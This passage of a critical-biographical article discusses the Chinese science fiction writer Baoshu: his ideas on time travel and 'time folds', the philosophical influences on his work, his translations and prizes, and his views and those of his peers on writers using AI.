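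### Clock time, loops and time folds

In a UCCA talk on 18 May 2025, which he shared with the artist Cao Shu, Baoshu explained why he thinks people write such stories. His main argument is clear from UCCA's account, but the details need to be read with some care. For example, the account attributes the four parallel lives in Paul Auster's novel *4 3 2 1* to a different Auster book, and it is impossible to tell whether the speaker or the interns who wrote it up made the mistake.

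Baoshu said that people in earlier societies understood time through natural and political cycles, such as the movements of the sun and moon or the rise and fall of dynasties. Newton's physics turned time into a uniform line that anyone could measure without looking at the sky. In the nineteenth century, clocks and railway timetables brought this uniform time into daily life, and people learned to organise themselves by it. They also began to feel cut off from the rest of time, because society changed so fast that nobody could return to the world of their childhood, and human history looked tiny beside the Earth's 4.5 billion years.

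In his view, time-travel stories answered a longing for times people could no longer reach. Mark Twain still needed something close to magic to send his Connecticut Yankee to King Arthur's court. In 1895 H. G. Wells used a machine, which suited readers who already admired devices for crossing space. Parallel-world stories respond to a different worry. A modern life could easily have gone another way at several points, including the university entrance examination, the choice of a job and marriage, and people keep wondering about the road they didn't take.

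People told stories about time passing strangely long before they had timetables, which is one objection to Baoshu's theory. In an old Chinese legend, a woodcutter stops to watch immortals playing a board game, and when he gets up, the handle of his axe has rotted away and everyone he knew is dead. But he doesn't choose to travel through time and can't go back. Baoshu's theory better explains why later writers wanted to control such travel.

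He argued that time loops are both a symptom of modern routine and a refuge from it. Someone who does the same job every day can easily feel stuck in a fragment of time, and the loop expresses how powerless that person feels. It is also a refuge because, while everything else keeps changing, the loop always returns to a point its hero knows, much as a player returns to a saved position in a video game. This fits *Groundhog Day* well but *Ruins of Time* less neatly, since a loop that traps the whole world with no way out offers little refuge.

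The most original part of the talk was Baoshu's idea of "time folds" (时间褶皱), the hidden traces that a possibility leaves in the present after history has eliminated it. His main example was Mars, which many people in the late nineteenth century believed had canals and inhabitants who had dug them. The Russian novel *Red Star* put a communist utopia there, and the dream of reaching Mars motivated some of the early work on spaceflight. After the canals turned out not to exist, people largely forgot how influential the belief had been.

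He found a Chinese equivalent in the Shuguang ("Dawn") programme, a plan for crewed spaceflight that China abandoned in the 1970s. In his story 我们的火星人 ("Our Martians"), the programme continues in a parallel history under the threat of nuclear war. Baoshu starts with a future that people in China had planned, whereas most alternate history starts by changing an outcome, as when Philip K. Dick lets Germany win the Second World War in *The Man in the High Castle*. Baoshu thinks a country that develops quickly has to keep discarding such futures, and that fiction can recover the hopes and injuries that went with them.

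The idea is appealing, but it isn't obvious how to tell a fold from a project that people have forgotten. Baoshu can point to the traces for Mars, but for Shuguang the published account gives only his own story.

Baoshu is just as interested in how foreign the past would be. In his 三国献面记 (roughly "Presenting Noodles in the Three Kingdoms"), a time traveller goes back to the wars of the third century and needs six months just to learn the language. He struggles with the food and customs, a careless remark nearly gets him killed, and he finds that the famous heroes of the period treat human life as worthless. In popular Chinese time-travel romances, by contrast, a modern hero arrives in a past dynasty and gets on fairly well.

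### The philosophy student

Philosophy shows most clearly in "What Has Passed Shall in Kinder Light Appear", where Jean-Paul Sartre appears as a character. Sartre held that people have no fixed nature and make themselves through what they choose to do. Xie is a good test of this idea, because he can choose how to behave but can't prevent any of the disasters ahead of him. Philosophy also shows in the talk at UCCA, which opened with the question of what time is. Baoshu answered by asking how the concept had changed, as a philosopher might.

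In other stories, the influence of philosophy is harder to prove. "Tasting the Future Delicacy Three Times" ends with the words "I eat, therefore I am", a joke on Descartes about people who have almost stopped thinking, but a writer could make it without having studied philosophy. The story may also remind readers of John Stuart Mill's claim that it is better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig, or of Robert Nozick's imaginary machine that supplies any experience its user wants. Both fit the story well, and Baoshu has very likely read them, but whether he had them in mind is a guess. Nietzsche's influence on *Ruins of Time* is also a guess, since many film-makers have used a repeating day without drawing on Nietzsche.

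Baoshu describes how he works in terms of science as much as philosophy. He told the UCCA audience that he was hopeless at drawing as a child but fairly good at science, and that he used to think of his writing as rational deduction in which images hardly mattered. A visit to Paris in 2012 changed his mind. He came to believe that his writing had always had something irrational underneath, which he had merely been putting into logical-looking plots. He called it Dionysian, Nietzsche's word for the intoxicated side of art. He said that better novelists draw on this side more, and that he didn't think he had reached their level. Since the Paris visit, he has made a point of going to exhibitions.

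## Awards, other literary work and views on AI writing

Baoshu visited Paris in the year he began writing full time. He published quickly at first. His story collection *The Song of Ancient Earth* (古老的地球之歌) came out in 2012, and he followed *Ruins of Time* with two books in 2014, *Garuda* (金翅鸟) and 伏地龙. He also signed with Zuibook, the publishing business of Guo Jingming, a novelist and film director with a huge teenage readership. Biographical notes don't date the contract, and recent ones no longer mention it.

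It is unclear how many novels Baoshu has written. The Berggruen Institute counted six in its note on him as a fellow but nine in a 2025 biography. He may have written three in between. The count of nine also includes *The Seven Kingdoms Galaxy Saga*, which sounds like a series, so the Institute may have started counting its volumes separately.

### Translating, editing and the fellowship

His best-known translation is of *Star Maker* (1937) by Olaf Stapledon, an English novelist with a doctorate in philosophy. The narrator leaves his body, travels among the stars and joins his mind to those of other beings until they form a single cosmic mind. It finally meets the Star Maker, who creates one universe after another. *The Redemption of Time* also has merged minds and a succession of universes. Baoshu may have got these ideas from Stapledon, but merged minds are common in science fiction, and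 Liu Cixin had already ended his trilogy with a universe about to start again.

Baoshu has edited two anthologies of Chinese science fiction on different subgenres, according to the Institute's note. *Future Kinship Files* (未来亲子档案), which is about parents and children, includes stories by Liu Cixin and Wang Jinkang. He discussed it in his May 2025 talk at UCCA, where he argued that science fiction has used the family since *Frankenstein* to mark who counts as human. In that novel, the creature asks for a mate and Frankenstein refuses because he fears a new species, which leads to the tragedy.

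He called himself mostly conservative on the subject. He argued that the family comes from a human nature that evolved over a very long time, and that a radical attempt to abolish it would probably end in catastrophe, as earlier attempts had. An English summary of the same talk, the Berggruen Institute's *III. Machines, Dreams, and Journeying Through Time*, notes this but also describes both speakers as agreeing that future families might not depend on blood. In UCCA's fuller Chinese text, the artist Cao Shu argues for that and Baoshu resists it, so the agreement probably originated in the summary.

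The Berggruen Institute is an American think tank with a research centre at Peking University, Baoshu's old university. During his fellowship in 2022–2023 he wrote many of the stories in *You Are Already in the Future* (你已生活在未来), a 2025 book about what rapid technical change does to families and couples. Some of the contents are older, including "My College Entrance Exam" (我的高考), which he wrote around 2013 and set in 2027. Its characters originally kept in touch by text message. According to *When Sci-Fi Meets Brain Science*, the Institute's account of an event for the book, he realised while preparing the manuscript in 2025 that people had moved on to other ways of messaging, so he had to rewrite the details.

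Besides his seat on the China Writers Association's science fiction committee, he is on the executive council of the national association of popular science writers, according to the Beijing Youth Daily report on NetEase.

### The prizes

Most of Baoshu's prizes come from the science fiction world, but in 2026 he also won two from general literary organisations. These are the prizes and shortlistings with a clear date:

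| Year | Prize | Work | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | Chinese Nebula Award | *Ruins of Time* | Winner, novel |
| 2020 | Chinese Nebula Award, 11th round | 天象祭司 | Gold award, novella |
| 2024 | Hugo Award | "Tasting the Future Delicacy Three Times" | Finalist, short story |
| June 2026 | Mao Dun Newcomer Award | His work in general | One of ten winners |
| September 2026 | Yu Dafu Fiction Prize | 未来故事 | Top prize, novella |
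| November 2026 | Tianwen contest | *The Sky of Kukulkan* | Best novel |

Biographies often credit him with six Chinese Nebulas and three Galaxy Awards. The Berggruen Institute confirms that he has won both prizes several times but gives no figures, and its biographies don't name the works that won him a Galaxy Award. Six Nebulas is possible, especially if the count includes lesser prizes, since a gold award implies lower ones. Neither figure is reliable enough yet to state as fact. He has also won the Hundred Flowers Literature Award and the Planet Award, and was shortlisted for Japan's Seiun Award for translated fiction.

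The Hugo shortlisting is Baoshu's best-known distinction abroad, though it is weaker evidence of interest among foreign readers than it seems. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention choose the Hugos, and members of the previous year's convention can also nominate. The 2023 convention was in Chengdu, so many Chinese fans could nominate for the 2024 awards. They probably helped a lot to put Baoshu's story on the ballot, and foreign voters then read it in translation. The American writer Naomi Kritzer won the award.

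The Mao Dun Newcomer Award commemorates the novelist Mao Dun, who came from Tongxiang in Zhejiang. It began in 2015 and is separate from the much more famous Mao Dun Literature Prize for novels, although the NetEase headline combines the two names. In the sixth round, ten writers won the main award and another ten won its section for online literature. The organisers presented the prizes in Tongxiang on 16 June 2026. Tongxiang and Haiyan, where Baoshu grew up, are both part of the city of Jiaxing.

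The award is open to writers aged 45 or under, according to Guangming Online, the website of a national newspaper, though Li describes it as one for writers under 45. Baoshu turned 45 in 2025, so he was 45 at most when judging opened that October. The committee chose the winners the following May. Baoshu won this newcomers' award fifteen years after his first book, and because it is given every two years, this was almost certainly his last chance to win it.

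The committee praised him, in Li's paraphrase, for expanding the possibilities of science fiction by exploring time, civilisations and the effect of technology on everyday life. At the ceremony, Baoshu said that he felt as if he were dreaming and that he wanted to carry on Mao Dun's spirit of inquiry and his response to the times, Zhejiang Daily reported.

The Yu Dafu Fiction Prize is perhaps the more striking success, because its judges had no particular reason to favour science fiction. Named after another Zhejiang writer, the prize is open to fiction in Chinese from anywhere and has no science fiction category. Baoshu won the top novella prize for 未来故事 ("Future Stories"), as Xinhua reported on 17 September. The organisers had picked thirty candidates in each category. Nine critics then cut the novellas to fifteen by signed ballot, according to 凤凰网's article on the shortlist, *第九届郁达夫小说奖终评备选作品诞生，00后作者入围*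 (2026). The judges in the final round also had to sign their votes, and a top prize required two thirds of the votes, according to Zhejiang Daily.

Two months later *The Sky of Kukulkan* won best novel in the third Tianwen contest, at the opening of Chengdu's science fiction week on 14 November. The contest had 2,280 valid entries, 146 of them from abroad. *Tianwen* means "questions to heaven" and is the title of an ancient poem that asks how the world began. Baoshu told Lu, Yin and Xu that the curiosity of the astronomers in his novel suited the name. The same contest gave a prize to a series made with AI. At the event, the organisers of Tianwen and the Chinese Nebula also announced a plan with the AI platform RunningHub to let digital creators adapt science fiction works with the authors' permission.

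### What he thinks of AI writing

Baoshu made his fullest remarks on AI writing on 12 September 2025, when he presented *You Are Already in the Future* at a Beijing bookshop with the neuroscientist Ge Jianqiao. He said that humanity was close to the singularity, the point at which technology changes faster than people can understand or control. He believed authors could no longer write as Isaac Asimov did, because so much that was once unimaginable had become ordinary. He added that new writers were less interested in robots, aliens and time travel.

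According to the Berggruen Institute, Baoshu thought AI could not yet replace people in writing science fiction. He found that its stories had too much jargon, left gaps and didn't hold together logically, so he considered a novel written entirely by AI unfit to publish. He also complained that some writers used software to stitch together other people's texts, and he worried about companies using algorithms to produce stories to suit each customer.

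Yet he also said that human-centred writing was already being displaced. The two opinions are consistent if he meant that authors would stop working alone well before AI could write without them. He advised writers to learn to use AI, for instance to get past a block or find a more exact word. He thought writers still had to work out how much help was acceptable.

In one story in the book, the main character uses AI to write a poem, and Baoshu himself wrote the poem with AI's help. This is about the easiest use of AI to defend, since the reader knows the character had help. It would be harder to justify if the character were supposed to be a gifted poet working alone.

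Baoshu's criticisms apply to the AI of 2025. AI has improved a great deal since then, and he doesn't seem to have revised his criticisms publicly. When Li interviewed him in August 2026, he discussed AI mainly as a subject for fiction. He said that science fiction writers had been writing about it for many years, and that each new technology raised new social questions they could use.

By then Chinese readers were arguing about a much larger use of AI. Hao Jingfang, who won a Hugo in 2016 for "Folding Beijing", said that AI's share of the writing had reached half in *Galaxy Academy* (银河学院), her science fiction series for children. The technology news site IT之家 reported in *科幻作家郝景芳承认新书的AI写作比重占到一半，引发网络争议* (2026) that a local news outlet in Shenzhen published the remark on 5 June 2026 and that it trended on Weibo on 15 June. Hao had also said that her editors kept praising how well she was writing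 that year. Some readers said she had given up her pen, and others admired her for admitting it. The original article is no longer online.

Hao replied that she hadn't meant that AI wrote half the story. She divides her work into more than thirty steps and uses AI for help with research, ideas and details. The central idea, the emotion and the final text are hers. She told the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News in October that she might ask AI for ten objects that could save the hero during an escape, then choose one. A volume of 50,000 or 60,000 characters used to take her more than two months and now takes about three weeks. She still types all the dialogue herself, because AI makes characters say directly what they want, whereas two people who long to make up after a quarrel may go on hurting each other.

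Her explanation doesn't fully account for the original report, in which she also said that readers couldn't tell which parts AI had written, implying that it had written some. In October she described having AI research and draft material on what Darwin and his crew ate and wore, then checking the facts and joining together what she could use. Some of AI's sentences may well remain in the book, so it is too simple to say either that AI wrote half of it or that AI only did the research.

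Baoshu and Hao would allow many of the same uses of AI and differ more over how to judge them. Hao thinks only the quality of the finished book and whether it copies anyone should matter, and she would like readers to compare human and AI-assisted writing without knowing which is which. Baoshu thinks the amount of help is an ethical question in itself. Hao's test would show whether readers can tell the difference, but a reader may have no complaint about the prose and still feel deceived.

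Chen Qiufan, who wrote the novel *Waste Tide* and is president of the World Chinese Science Fiction Association, raised another objection in November 2026. He told the Russian state news agency Sputnik that AI might become a great science fiction writer, but not within ten years, because it has no intentions of its own and does nothing until somebody instructs it. This is a weaker reason than Baoshu's complaint about quality, since many good novels began as commissions and an AI could also write an excellent one on request. Chen also asked whether such a story would belong to the machine, the people whose work it learned from or its engineers, which better writing would not settle.

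### Whether science fiction has a future as literature

In May 2025, an audience member at UCCA asked Baoshu whether science fiction was running out of imagination, since even the television series *Black Mirror* no longer shocked people as it once had. He replied that science fiction as literature might decline in the long run.

He reasoned that life had become so much like science fiction that everyone had begun to talk about its subjects, and he wondered why anyone would then need the novels. He had noticed that writers at literary conferences who once took no interest in AI now talked about language models, the metaverse and blockchain. He also mentioned Liu Cixin's frequent remark that film and television can do far more with the genre than prose can. AI-written books played little part in his reasoning.

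He thought writers still had plenty to do in the meantime. They could look for science fiction in small, everyday things, such as a minor invention or a conversation in which one person begins to suspect the other isn't real. They could also combine the genre with mystery, fantasy or history. He said that making something worth reading would be good enough.

He was more optimistic in August 2026, when he told Li that science fiction would keep expanding as technology changed society. Li was interviewing him for a state newspaper about a new novel, which may explain some of the difference. He also may not have changed his mind, since the genre could gain subjects and audiences even if fewer people read it in books.

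### His place in Chinese science fiction

Critics usually put Baoshu in the generation after the "Big Three" of Wang Jinkang, Liu Cixin and Han Song. Chinese critics often group writers by decade of birth, which places him just inside the 1980s group with writers such as Chen (1981) and Hao (1984). Ken Liu included Baoshu, Chen and Hao in *Broken Stars*.

Scholars have written relatively little about Baoshu. Welin's article covers one story, and Yang's thesis is mainly about the sequel and its fans. *再現「不可見」之物* (Song, 2016), an essay on the "new wave" of Chinese science fiction, discusses Liu, Han and Chen at length but doesn't mention Baoshu. By "new wave" Song means experimental and subversive writing that shows parts of Chinese reality which official accounts and conventional realism leave out.

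Song traces the movement back to *China 2185*, which Liu wrote in the spring of 1989 and which has only circulated online. He also analyses an unpublished story by Han in which the government makes the whole population work in its sleep. Baoshu's novella "What Has Passed Shall in Kinder Light Appear" would have suited Song's argument very well, because it too has a forbidden subject and circulated unofficially online. Much of Baoshu's other work fits less well. "Tasting the Future Delicacy Three Times" makes fun of companies and customers, and *The Sky of Kukulkan* is a historical adventure.

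Song begins with a comparison the writer Fei Dao made in 2010, the year of *Three-Body X*. Fei Dao called science fiction a lonely army lying in ambush in the wilderness of contemporary literature. The army might one day charge out and change everything, or it might amuse itself there until it died out. Baoshu's Yu Dafu prize suggests that literary judges, at least, are now aware of science fiction.

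The Berggruen Institute's summary of the UCCA talk connects Baoshu with philosophy more directly than other accounts do. According to it, his stories draw on Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger, who treated time as part of the structure of human experience. This is plausible, particularly as Leuven holds Husserl's papers and is a centre for the study of his work. But neither name appears in UCCA's longer account of the same talk, so the summary is weak evidence of what Baoshu studied at Leuven.

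Beyond the sequel, foreign readers know Baoshu mostly for his short fiction. Clarkesworld published "Preserve Her Memory" in September 2015, four months before "Everybody Loves Charles". According to the Beijing Youth Daily report, his work has been translated into more than ten languages. *The Redemption of Time* still seems to be his only novel in English. *Ruins of Time*, which won him his first major prize, would be the obvious one to translate next.
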